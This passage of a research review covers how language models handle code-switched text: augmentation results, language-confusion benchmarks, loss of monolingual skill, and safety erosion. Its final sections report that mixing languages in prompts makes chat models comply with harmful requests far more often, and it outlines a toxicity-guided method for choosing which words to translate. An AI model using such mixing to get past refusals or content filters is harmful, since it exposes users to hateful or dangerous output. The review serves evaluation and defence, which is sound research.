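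The bound covers natural code-switching only if the permitted set contains it. Programs that swap whole words or phrases would not produce switches inside a word, such as "Ni-li-try ku-m-call". A search also tests only some of the permitted mixes, so the true worst-case score may be lower than the lowest score found.

Some apparent failures may come from errors in the mixed text rather than from the model. In one of Tan and Joty's examples, Bumblebee renders the interest on a loan as "sự quan tâm", which is Vietnamese for interest in the sense of attention. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a mix keeps its meaning, because of errors in word alignment. If the meaning changes, the original label may no longer be correct.

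Even a valid lower bound can be too low to be informative. The large XLM-R scored 8% on the worst mixes and 75% on random ones, and its accuracy on natural mixes could lie anywhere in a wide range. Worst-case mixes can also rank models differently than random mixes do. mBERT did slightly better than the base XLM-R on Bumblebee's worst mixes but six points worse on random ones. If natural mixes behave more like random ones, the worst-case ranking would mislead a developer choosing an encoder for ordinary bilingual users.

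Tan and Joty asked bilingual people to mix some of the same sentences and printed the results beside Bumblebee's, but gave no accuracy scores for the human versions. *Code-mixed Sentiment and Hate-speech Prediction* (Yadav, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found that most models did slightly better on natural social media posts that mixed languages than on unmixed ones. The posts differ in content as well as language, so this doesn't show that mixing helps, but performance didn't collapse as it did under adversarial search. Worst-case scores matter more when someone tries many wordings to get past a content filter.

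### Newer models

No one appears to have replicated Tan and Joty's worst-case search or training method on models from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies use language mixes that don't depend on the model's answers, so their results are comparable to those in the random column of the 2021 test.

The losses are mostly modest. Mohamed and colleagues replaced nouns in English reading, exam and inference questions with words from another language. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 70% to 66% or 67%, depending on the other language. The 8B version started at 59% and lost 7 to 11 points, and training it to write such mixed text recovered 3 or 4 points. Winata and colleagues report an average relative loss of about 11% on factual questions. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.1 to 36.8.

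Larger losses also occur without an adversarial search. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026) tested document-ranking models on mixed-language text written by a language model. In the Japanese-English setting, the reranking score of e5-large-v2 fell from 60.2 to 25.8. The multilingual model Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 was more resilient but still lost about five points in Spanish-English.

*Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) repeats the test with premise and hypothesis in different languages on six newer models. It concludes that mixing doesn't reduce accuracy and can even improve it. But most of the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemma-7B scored only 17% on English pairs, so its rise to 33% on English-Hindi pairs means little. Fanar-9B, the most accurate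 model, scored 65.1% when both sentences were in English and between 43% and 61% when one of them was in another language. Phi-4 also did worse on mixed pairs, with 32% to 42% compared with 43% in English.

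## Tests on naturally code-switched text

Most of the experiments so far tested models on text in one language or on mixes made by a program. Testing how a model handles what bilingual people write and say requires social media posts, online comments or recorded conversations, with labels or transcripts made by people. Few such collections exist. Training with synthetic mixes has improved some models' results on these collections and worsened others', and it has tended to help most when the developer had little natural data.

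Some scores for "Hinglish" (mixed Hindi and English) come from tests that contain no natural text. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn English news headlines into Hinglish and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, to detect sarcasm. DistilBERT reached 84% accuracy on the mixed headlines, while four larger chat models without fine-tuning scored at most 62%. But Gemini wrote both the training and test mixes from the same prompt, and it put the Hindi words in Devanagari rather than the Latin letters common online. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DistilBERT would do on real posts.

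### Recent results from speech recognition

The clearest tests from 2025 and 2026 are in speech recognition. In *Improving Code-Switching ASR with Code-Mixing Guided Synthetic Speech*, Yeo, Li and colleagues (2026) used SEAME, a collection of recorded Mandarin-English conversations. They trained a speech generator to switch languages more faithfully, using the Code-Mixing Index as a guide, then fine-tuned the multilingual recogniser Whisper Large on its output. The error rate fell from 12.1% to 8.9% on one test set and from 17.8% to 14.2% on the other.

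*Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for English and German, one of Whisper's strongest language pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on only synthetic mixes more than tripled the error rate on switched words in some set-ups. It also raised the German error rate by up to 418%, which would turn a rate of 5% into about 26%. Neither more data nor more elaborate generation fixed this. Synthetic speech became useful only when the researchers changed how they combined the new training with the model's existing abilities.

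Whisper's strength in German probably explains part of the contrast. Similarly, XLM-R gained less from mixing than the weaker mBERT did. The two studies also used different training methods.

*HiKE* (2025) compared natural and synthetic training data for Korean-English speech. The synthetic data consisted of Korean and English recordings joined end to end, so the language changed only between utterances. Fine-tuning on it cut both the overall error rate and the error rate on switched words by more than 13%. Natural recordings with switches inside sentences helped more on every measure except the two error rates for speech that changed language between sentences, as the joined recordings did.

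### GLUECoS

The standard tests on written text are older. Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2020), in *GLUECoS*, assembled 11 data sets of mixed text, seven in English-Hindi and four in English-Spanish, much of it from social media. They cover six tasks:

- identifying the language of each word;
- labelling parts of speech;
- finding names;
- classifying sentiment;
- answering questions;
- natural language inference about conversations, with no neutral label.

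Only English-Hindi has data for the last two tasks.

Khanuja and colleagues also adapted mBERT to mixed text before fine-tuning it on each task. They trained it to predict hidden words, first in synthetic mixes that followed the equivalence constraint and then in natural ones. They used 2 million synthetic sentences for English-Hindi and 8 million for English-Spanish, but only 93,000 natural sentences for each pair, less than 5% of the total. The table shows the tasks with the largest changes. Scores are F1, except for inference, which is measured by accuracy.

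| Task | Languages | mBERT | Adapted mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | English-Hindi | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| Names | English-Spanish | 59.7 | 61.8 |
| Sentiment | English-Hindi | 58.2 | 59.4 |
| Sentiment | English-Spanish | 66.0 | 69.3 |
| Inference | English-Hindi | 61.1 | 63.1 |
| Question answering | English-Hindi | 72.0 | 68.0 |

Adaptation improved nine of the 11 scores, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. Khanuja and colleagues call the two losses small, but the four-point drop in question answering is the largest change in either direction. It may still be noise, since that test has only 63 questions.

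The average gain was 1.5 points in English-Spanish and 0.6 in English-Hindi. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that script and spelling may partly explain the difference. The Hindi was written in Latin letters with irregular spellings, and a program converted it to Devanagari before mBERT processed it, which could introduce errors. English-Spanish also had four times as many synthetic sentences.

The experiment can't show how much the synthetic sentences contributed, because it didn't include a version of mBERT adapted on natural sentences alone. The synthetic sentences were far more numerous, but mBERT's training ended with ten passes over the natural ones.

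### Equal amounts of real and synthetic text

In *BERTologiCoMix*, Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury (2021) adapted mBERT separately on three kinds of code-switched text, using 100,000 sentences of each, and tested each version on the GLUECoS tasks. The first kind was synthetic text made by swapping aligned words without regard to grammar, the second was synthetic text that followed the equivalence constraint, and the third was real text from Twitter and online forums.

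They conclude that real text helps most and that training on synthetic text tends to make mBERT perform worse than the original model. Their scores only weakly support this. The averages below are calculated from their results, with and without the inference test.

| Text used to adapt mBERT | All 11 data sets | Without inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Swapped words | 75.7 | 77.0 |
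| Grammatical mixes | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| Real mixes | 75.8 | 77.3 |

The low average for grammatical mixes comes entirely from inference, where the score fell from 63.3 to 55.2. That test has 130 examples, and the score had a standard deviation of 6.5 points over five training runs. On the other ten data sets, training on real text gave scores about 0.3 points higher on average than training on the synthetic kinds, mostly because of question answering, another small test. The experiment mainly shows that 100,000 sentences of any kind changed mBERT's scores very little, though real text may well be better. Santy and colleagues also tried training on synthetic text followed by real text, as in GLUECoS, and found no meaningful pattern.

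They then looked for changes inside the model. mBERT has 144 attention heads, components that determine how much each word's vector draws on the other words. For each head, they calculated its average attention $x$ on a sentence and measured how much this revealed about whether the sentence was mixed or monolingual, $y$:

$$R_{x,y} = H(x) - H(x \mid y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a head behaves in the same way on both kinds of sentence, $R$ is zero. Adapting mBERT on any mixed text raised the average, and more heads responded as the training text went from swapped words to grammatical mixes to real ones.

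The small changes in task scores suggest that adaptation made the encoder better at telling mixed text from monolingual text, but no better at understanding mixed text. The comparison also favoured the model adapted on real text, because the mixed test sentences came from the same collections as that text. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they concern one encoder that had seen very little mixed text in its original training.

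### How much natural data is already available

GLUECoS and *BERTologiCoMix* used unlabelled code-mixed text, but a program can also produce labelled text. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis*, Zeng (2024) gave GPT-4 between 15 and 50 real posts at a time and had it write new ones with a given sentiment. Zeng then fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-T, a version of XLM-R trained further on tweets, with and without the new posts. The test sets contained real Spanish-English tweets and Malayalam-English YouTube comments.

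| Natural training examples | Encoder | F1, natural only | F1, with GPT-4's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 Spanish-English | XLM-T | 0.547 | 0.598 |
| 3,000 Spanish-English | mBERT | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| 12,194 Spanish-English | XLM-T | 0.588 | 0.603 |
| 12,194 Spanish-English | mBERT | 0.503 | 0.533 |
| 3,452 Malayalam-English | XLM-T | 0.843 | 0.763 |
| 3,452 Malayalam-English | mBERT | 0.737 | 0.745 |

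The paper's headline gain of 9.32% is the relative improvement in the first row, or about five points. With four times as much natural data, XLM-T gained only 1.5 points. The 50,000 synthetic posts cost about $38 and improved XLM-T slightly more than 9,000 extra human-labelled tweets, which Zeng estimates would cost about $1,500 to label. That makes synthetic data good value for a developer with a few thousand natural examples.

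The baseline may have been weak for other reasons. Zeng lists an F1 of 0.649 for the XLM-T model that Li and Murray trained on 3,000 natural examples without augmentation, higher than any of the Spanish-English scores above. Differences in other training details may therefore matter as much as the synthetic posts.

In Malayalam-English, XLM-T was already accurate, and adding synthetic posts lowered its F1 by eight points. Zeng attributes this partly to the high baseline and partly to how the synthetic posts mixed the languages. The real comments were mostly Malayalam with some English words, but GPT-4 often wrote English with some Malayalam words. The training schedule may also have contributed. For Spanish-English, Zeng gradually phased out the synthetic posts and finished training on natural tweets alone. Malayalam-English training had a single stage, in which synthetic posts outnumbered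 natural ones by more than four to one.

A native speaker rated GPT-4's Malayalam-English posts as natural slightly more often than the real comments. Generated text can therefore sound natural and still differ from what a particular group of users writes. How closely a generator matches real usage also varies between language pairs. *CS-Sum* (2025) compared dialogues code-switched by Gemini with dialogues code-switched by people. The switching patterns were similar for English-Tamil and English-Malay, but the mismatch was four to five times larger for English-Chinese.

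Zeng also tested a simpler generator that translated random parts of English tweets into Spanish. Adding its output to the full set of natural tweets lowered XLM-T's F1 from 0.588 to 0.563. (The paper also gives this loss as 16.5%, but that figure uses the score from training on the translated tweets alone.) Random replacement can therefore hurt performance on naturally code-switched text, even though it often improves transfer to monolingual text. The translated tweets came from different collections than the natural ones, so differences in topic and style may have contributed to the drop.

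### Topic and style

Samanta, Ganguly and Chakrabarti (2019), in *Improved Sentiment Detection via Label Transfer from Monolingual to Synthetic Code-Switched Text*, examined the effect of such differences. Their program takes a labelled English tweet and replaces a phrase or clause, often one that expresses a strong opinion, with the matching part of a translation, written in Latin letters. It then translates the results back into English and keeps those closest to the original.

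The study trained a small neural network, of an older type than the encoders above, and tested it on four collections of real posts. The synthetic text came from five sets of English tweets, and the table averages accuracy over the five.

| Test posts | Real only | Synthetic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi-English, Twitter | 52.3% | 44.6% | 54.1% |
| Hindi-English, Facebook | 65.4% | 49.2% | 65.9% |
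| Spanish-English, Twitter | 42.6% | 38.1% | 45.7% |
| Bengali-English | 55.2% | 44.4% | 59.2% |

Synthetic text alone was worse than real text in every case, but adding it to real text helped. Samanta and colleagues emphasise larger gains, up to 6.2 points with this training method, which come from taking the best of the five sources for each test.

Synthetic text tended to help less when its features in the network were further from those of the test posts. The correlation between this distance and the accuracy gain was −0.48, and −0.66 when the network trained on synthetic text alone.

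An experiment on the Facebook posts suggests that much of the problem came from differences in topic rather than artificial mixing. The posts came from the pages of two public figures, the politician Narendra Modi and the actor Salman Khan. The network was 52.3% accurate when trained on real posts from one page and tested on the other, compared with 65.4% when trained on posts from both. Training on the other page was thus only about three points better than training on synthetic text made from unrelated English tweets. Splitting the posts probably also left less training data, so topic may not explain the whole drop. Developers may gain more from choosing source text that resembles their users' messages than from making the switches more realistic.

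### Label balance in hate-speech detection

Hate-speech detection is closer to safety work than sentiment analysis is. Samanta and colleagues applied the same method to about 4,000 real Hindi-English tweets, 1,500 hateful or abusive and 2,500 normal. The F1 score was 0.48 with real training data, 0.51 with synthetic data and 0.53 with both. They attribute the advantage of synthetic over real data to the class imbalance in the real tweets, which a program can avoid by generating more hateful examples.

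The imbalance probably led the network trained on real tweets to label almost every tweet normal. The network had a recall of 0.62, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.48. If the scores for the two classes are weighted by their size, a classifier that labels every tweet normal has a recall of $2{,}500/4{,}000 \approx 0.63$, a precision of $0.625^2 \approx 0.39$ and an F1 of about 0.48. Anything that made the network predict both classes would have raised its F1.

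Samanta and colleagues did not try the simpler remedy of rebalancing the real tweets, for example by giving the hateful ones more weight in training. Without that comparison, the gain of three to five points can't be credited to code-switching.

### Monolingual examples as an alternative

Labelled examples in each language separately can also help a model with mixed text. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024) trained five multilingual encoders, with and without extra layers, to detect hate in Hindi-English tweets. They used ordinary Hindi and English hate-speech data sets and no synthetic mixed text. The table shows the best F1 for the hateful class among the ten models.

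| Training data | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Mixed tweets | 0.54 |
| English posts | 0.54 |
| Hindi posts | 0.60 |
| Mixed tweets with Hindi and English posts | 0.63 |

Flagging every tweet as hateful would score 0.53 on this test, so the models trained only on mixed tweets or only on English posts were weak. Adding posts in both languages clearly improved the scores, and a few examples were enough. The encoder MuRIL reached 0.62 with 200 posts in each language, and adding up to 1,400 in each left it between 0.61 and 0.63. Simple word-counting classifiers mostly did not improve with the extra posts, and one became much worse. This method therefore seems to require the links between languages that the encoders already have.

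The Hindi posts helped more than the English ones even though they were in Devanagari and most of the test tweets were in Latin letters, so a matching script is not always essential. Mazumder and colleagues suggest the Hindi posts helped more because the tweets were mostly Hindi, with about 39% of their words in the other language, and because the posts came from the same culture. English data with Hindi words mixed in would still lack insults and targets that appear only in Hindi discussions.

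In speech recognition, Mazumder and Anil report that adding ordinary Mandarin and English recordings lowered one recogniser's error rate on SEAME by 4.6 percentage points. Synthetic mixes lowered another's by 2.0 to 3.2 points. Because the recognisers differed, this doesn't show that monolingual data is better, but it is a serious alternative to synthetic mixes. Mazumder and Anil also consider it unclear whether synthetic mixes beat other kinds of augmentation. Neither Zeng nor Samanta and colleagues report how their classifiers would have done with monolingual labelled posts in both languages.

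Even the best hate-speech classifier that Mazumder, Kumar and Patro trained would be unreliable as a filter. It missed about a third of the hateful tweets, and about 40% of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. Sarcastic and subjective cases remained difficult after the researchers added the monolingual posts.

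## Side effects on output language, monolingual skill and existing safety

Training on mixed-language text could make a model answer in the wrong language, perform worse in a language it already handled well, or weaken its existing safety training. These harms need separate tests, and some of the experiments that report gains from mixing could not have detected them. For example, Asano and colleagues scored their models by which multiple-choice option had the highest probability. Because the models never had to write a sentence, this test would have missed a tendency to write in the wrong language.

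### Scoring language confusion

A model shows language confusion when it answers in a language the user did not ask for or expect, or drifts between languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for it that covers 15 languages. Some prompts are entirely in one language, such as Arabic, and the user expects an answer in that language. In others, the user writes in English and explicitly asks for an answer in another language.

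A program splits each answer into lines and runs a language detector on them. Let $R$ be the set of answers, $E_L$ those with a line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ those with a stray foreign word. The line-level and word-level pass rates are

$$\mathrm{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \mathrm{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|},$$

and the overall score is their harmonic mean, $2 \cdot \mathrm{LPR} \cdot \mathrm{WPR} / (\mathrm{LPR} + \mathrm{WPR})$. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in pure Arabic. Its WPR is 100%, because that rate covers only the answer that passed the line check. Its LPR is 1%, which brings the overall score down to about 2%.

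Llama 3 70B Instruct had an average LPR of 46.0% on prompts in a single language, and 0% in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1, averaged 99.0%. When English prompts asked for a response in another language, Llama 3 averaged 30.3% and Llama 3.1 averaged 81.4%. These results are from 2024, but they show how much language confusion can change between two versions of a model.

The word check is rough. It detects only English words in languages with a non-Latin script, and only characters from other scripts in languages with Latin letters, so a French word in a Spanish answer passes. The benchmark also assumes that every user wants an answer in one language, which isn't always true of people who mix languages themselves.

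### Whether mixed training causes language confusion

The most direct evidence comes from Yoo and colleagues, who counted how many of their Korean model's outputs contained any mixed text.

| Training | Summaries with mixed text | Translations into Korean with mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary Korean and English | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Curriculum with mixed text | 3.6% | 2.3% |

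Unintended code-switching rose several-fold under Yoo and colleagues' curriculum, but it rose at least as much in the model trained only on ordinary text. They conclude that the curriculum does not cause unintended code-switching, but it is more exact to say that it caused no more than ordinary Korean training did.

Pretraining teaches a model to produce text like its training data, so the curriculum trained this model extensively to write mixed Korean and English. But the curriculum ended with a billion tokens of ordinary text, which may have suppressed the mixing. The result might be different for a model whose training ends on mixed answers, like the one that Mohamed and colleagues trained to blend sentences on request.

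Other experiments confirm that a model's switching habits can change without mixed examples. Lin and Jurgens elicited helpful code-switching by fine-tuning their models on tasks that did not demonstrate it. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers to mainly Korean prompts contained characters from unrelated scripts, such as Russian or Japanese. For OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the rate rose from 0.24% in the base version to 1.88% after supervised fine-tuning, 7.77% after preference training and 10.25% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Qwen models showed a similar rise. None of these stages was intended to teach the models to mix scripts.

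### Unexpected switching and the sparse-autoencoder remedy

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SASFT*, looked for the cause inside models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. For an internal vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$f(x) = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}},$$

where each entry of $f(x)$ gives the strength of one feature before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero. To find a Chinese feature, Deng and colleagues calculated how much more active each feature was on average in Chinese text than in other languages, and took the features with the largest difference.

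A model's Chinese feature grew stronger just before the model inserted Chinese into an answer in another language. Subtracting a multiple of that feature's direction from the model's vector at the token before the switch made the model switch to Chinese less often. Subtracting an English feature had little effect, so the reduction wasn't simply due to disturbing the model.

Their remedy, SASFT, builds this correction into fine-tuning. Let $S_L$ be the features of the unwanted language $L$. For training text in another language $j$, the loss is

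$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{s \in S_L} \max\left(0,\, f_s(x) - \alpha_j\right)\right],$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's estimated average strength in language $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the feature is stronger than usual for that language. After training, the model runs without the autoencoder.

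Deng and colleagues fine-tuned five models and measured how often their answers wrongly contained Chinese, Russian or Korean script. The table gives some results for the larger training sets.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Korean | 3.45% | 0.73% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Korean | 0.81% | 0.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 1.16% | 0.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 0.57% | 0.46% |
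| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96% | 0.66% |

SASFT cut unexpected switching by more than half in 23 of 30 comparisons. A simpler penalty, which lowers the probability of every token in the unwanted language, did so in eight. Reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in the right language gave inconsistent results, and in one case raised switching from 0.37% to 0.95%. SASFT changed most scores on general tests by at most a point or two, though Qwen3-8B lost 2.9 points on one of them.

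The training data contained separate examples in several languages rather than deliberately mixed sentences, so this is further evidence that confusion can arise without augmentation. The choice of data can matter a great deal. Qwen3-1.7B inserted Chinese into 0.68% of its answers after ordinary fine-tuning on about 110,000 public examples. *Sparse Autoencoder-guided Supervised Finetuning to Mitigate Unexpected Code-Switching in LLMs* (2025), a preprint of the same work, reports a rate of 37.44% after fine-tuning on 130,000 private examples. The test prompts may account for part of the gap.

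If SASFT were combined with code-switching augmentation, its penalty would have to exempt the inserted words, because a Chinese word in an English training sentence should activate Chinese features. Otherwise the two methods would work against each other. Deng and colleagues count any Chinese character as an error when the answer should not contain Chinese, and they tested only single-language prompts. Their experiment therefore can't show whether SASFT would stop a model from mixing languages when a user wants mixed output.

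*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) describes a filter that acts while the model is writing and reduces language confusion about tenfold in models that answer without first reasoning. The study also compares how often the filtered models and the reference answers code-switch, to check whether the filter suppresses legitimate mixing.

### Choosing an answer language for a mixed prompt

When a prompt mixes languages, the model has to infer which language the user expects in the answer. Oh and colleagues found that users specified the response language in only 45 of 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English. Their OLA benchmark tests whether models can infer the expected language. Its simpler prompts insert noun phrases from one language into a sentence in the other, as in "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", a question about warm-up sets before exercise. Native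 speakers judged that the answer should be in the matrix language, here English. For over 92% of the prompts, they said an answer in the wrong language would be a nuisance or worse.

The models answered too often in Korean. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 21.7% of the mainly English prompts in English, and GPT-5.1 only 24.4%. All five models did almost perfectly when the prompt named the language, so they could write in the right language but failed to infer which one it was. They tended to follow superficial cues, such as the share of Korean characters and the language of the last word.

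Oh and colleagues then trained OLMo on preference pairs. They made 1,079 mixed-language prompts and matched each with a preferred answer in the matrix language and a rejected one in the other language. None of the training prompts mixed Chinese and English, but the model's rate of answering in English still rose from 32.47% to 47.97% on mainly English prompts with Chinese words (the paper's results table gives 49.07% for the second figure).

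The results in Korean and English were uneven. The share of correct answers to English prompts with Korean words rose from 57.4% to 66.3%. Among harder prompts, the share rose from 77.8% to 84.0% for Korean instructions about English passages but fell from 47.9% to 43.8% for English instructions about Korean passages.

Synthetic mixes can therefore reduce language confusion when the preferred answers are in the right language. But a program generated the inserted phrases in both the training and test prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about natural code-switching. The scoring also considers only the main language of an answer, so preference training could improve the score without removing stray characters.

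Instructing a model to answer in the matrix language is easier than training it to do so, but less reliable. When Oh and colleagues added such an instruction, the share of mainly English prompts answered in English rose from 21.7% to 96.5% for Gemini but fell from 75.2% to 26.0% for Qwen 2.5.

### Loss of skill in a single language

The clearest case of monolingual loss comes from speech recognition. *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* fine-tuned Whisper on synthetic recordings of German sentences containing English words. The table shows error rates on ordinary German, ordinary English, and the English words in a mixed test set.

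| Fine-tuning | Synthetic recordings | German | English | Switched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.5% | 13.6% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 1,000 | 44.2% | 66.1% | 82.3% |
| Standard | about 246,000 | 13.0% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| Bayesian | 1,000 | 11.6% | 15.0% | 23.6% |
| Bayesian | about 246,000 | 9.3% | 13.6% | 20.8% |

The first standard run produced the 418% relative increase in German errors. More data reduced the damage, but even the largest set left Whisper worse than before on all three measures.

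Standard fine-tuning here means low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights $W$ and learns a correction made of two small matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB,$$

where $r$ is the small dimension that $A$ and $B$ share and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The Bayesian version learns a mean and a spread for each entry of $A$ and $B$. A penalty pulls these towards a narrow distribution centred on zero, so most of the correction stays negligible unless the data strongly support a change.

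The Bayesian method avoided most of the harm, though German errors remained about 9% higher in relative terms than in the original model. Its gains on switched words were measured on a test set of read sentences. On recorded conversations, standard fine-tuning again reduced performance, while the Bayesian method kept it close to the original level.

Both methods used the same learning rate and up to 30,000 training steps, enough for at least 30 passes through the smallest data set. Standard fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have done less damage.

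The size of the loss is a poor guide to what would happen with text, because Whisper learned from computer-generated voices with German and English segments joined together, and the artificial sound may have caused some of the damage. But the risk also applies to text. Developers often fine-tune language models with LoRA too, and a narrow set of examples can overwrite abilities the model already had. A model's strongest languages can lose the most, so developers should test those as well as the languages they hope to improve.

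The best comparison for text shows a smaller loss of English skill, and mixing languages did not increase it. Yoo and colleagues' smaller model scored 56.5% on English exam questions before training, 51.2% after training on ordinary Korean and English, and 51.8% after training only on word-level mixes.

### Erosion of existing safety

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this in nine languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues generated 1,000 harmless English requests with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small chat models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on one language at a time.

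The models received 440 harmful prompts in English and in the fine-tuning language, both before and after fine-tuning. Native speakers reviewed the translations. The table shows how often the three smallest models complied (their attack success rate).

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English prompts, before | English prompts, after | Same-language prompts, before | Same-language prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
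| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | as for English | as for English |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | as for English | as for English |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | as for English | as for English |
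| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Qwen's lower rates probably don't mean that it became safer, because it also answered fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was deteriorating.

Gemma-3-4B had the largest relative increase, complying with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts after fine-tuning in Portuguese as before. But fine-tuning this model in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful English prompts, so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that safety had improved.

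Scores on general exam questions didn't reliably predict compliance either. In Gemma-3-1B, compliance tended to rise with exam scores, while in Llama-3.2-1B it rose as scores fell. Internal measurements were also hard to interpret. Hawkins and colleagues tracked the difference between each model's average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. English fine-tuning changed this difference most in five of the six models, but often changed compliance least.

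A weaker LoRA correction helped only partly. Reducing the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ from 8 to 2 lowered Gemma-3-1B's compliance with English prompts after Portuguese fine-tuning from 72.0% to 36.8%. Its compliance with Portuguese prompts was still 42.5%, more than double the original rate.

Hawkins and colleagues used translated examples, each in a single language, so their results are only indirect evidence about mixed text. They found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can still weaken refusals, and there is no obvious reason mixed examples would be an exception. Mixing could do more damage than translation, or less. Repeating the test with a mixed version of the same 1,000 examples would settle the question for these models. The fine-tuned models also answered a small share of the English prompts in the fine-tuning language, so language confusion can accompany the loss of safety.

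Yoo and colleagues found little difference in safety between a model trained on a mixed-language curriculum and one trained on ordinary text. The curriculum-trained model refused 82.4% of harmful English prompts and 72.8% of Korean ones, compared with 82.0% and 71.5% for the model trained on ordinary text, but its answers to the English prompts were slightly more harmful on average. The researchers give no refusal rates for the model before either kind of training, so both kinds could have reduced its safety by a similar amount.

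### Ordinary text, training order and preference training

Keeping ordinary text in the training data is the best-supported way to protect monolingual skill. When Yoo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 on Korean alone, its score on English exam questions fell from 70.3% to 62.8%. When they added ordinary English to the Korean, the score fell only to 66.7%, roughly half the loss. In the SynCS experiments, the gains shrank when most of the scarce Chinese text contained English, which also suggests keeping some text unmixed. The speech study fine-tuned Whisper only on synthetic mixes, so it doesn't show whether adding ordinary German recordings would have protected the model as well as the Bayesian method did.

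Language confusion rose in Yoo and colleagues' unmixed model, so ordinary text does not prevent it by itself. Marchisio and colleagues found that fine-tuning on instructions in several languages reduced confusion but did not eliminate it. Hawkins and colleagues did not test whether adding safety examples to the harmless ones would preserve refusals.

Training order made little difference to English skill. Yoo and colleagues' smaller model scored 52.3% on English exam questions after the curriculum and 51.9% after training on the same text in random order, both well below its original 56.5%. They measured unintended language mixing only for the curriculum, so it is unclear whether ending with ordinary text helped limit the mixing.

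Researchers have tested preference training mainly as a remedy for language confusion. Marchisio and colleagues found that it partly helped, and Oh and colleagues reduced the confusion with little more than a thousand preference pairs, which rewarded only the right choice of language. Oh and colleagues did not report whether the trained model kept its general abilities or still refused harmful requests, so a developer adopting the method would need to check both.

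## Safety behaviour observed on mixed-language prompts

Chat models that refuse harmful requests in English often comply when the same requests mix languages. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest effects in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. The open models they tested gave harmful answers to 9% of English prompts and 69% of mixed-language prompts, with rates above 90% for Arabic and Hindi. The models also failed on real social media text, so the problem isn't limited to synthetic text generated by one program.

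Many of the prompts are loaded questions about social groups, such as one that assumes immigrants ruin the environment. The figures therefore reflect how models respond to hateful stereotypes more than how they respond to requests for dangerous instructions.

GPT-4o labelled the answers as harmful or safe. Native speakers who checked samples of its labels disagreed with 17% in Hindi and 20% in Bengali. Errors on that scale could not explain the whole increase, because the rate of harmful answers would still be 49% even if 20% of all the mixed-language answers were safe ones wrongly labelled harmful.

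### Why models miss the harm

To find the cause, Banerjee and colleagues scored how much each word of a prompt influenced the model's output and compared the scores in the English and mixed versions. In the question about immigrants, the words "immigrants", "destruction" and "waste" stayed in English while most of the words around them changed to Bengali. Even so, their scores fell by as much as 0.6 from around 0.9 in the English version. Scores changed little for prompts whose answers were safe in both versions or harmful in both.

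Banerjee and colleagues conclude that mixing languages draws the model's attention away from the words that signal harm. The model's compliance could also explain why those words have less influence, since a refusal may depend on them more than an ordinary answer does.

They tested the idea by translating only a few words of each English question. To choose the words, they removed each word $w$ from the question $x$ and measured the change in a toxicity score $S$:

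$$\delta(w) = S(x) - S(x \setminus w).$$

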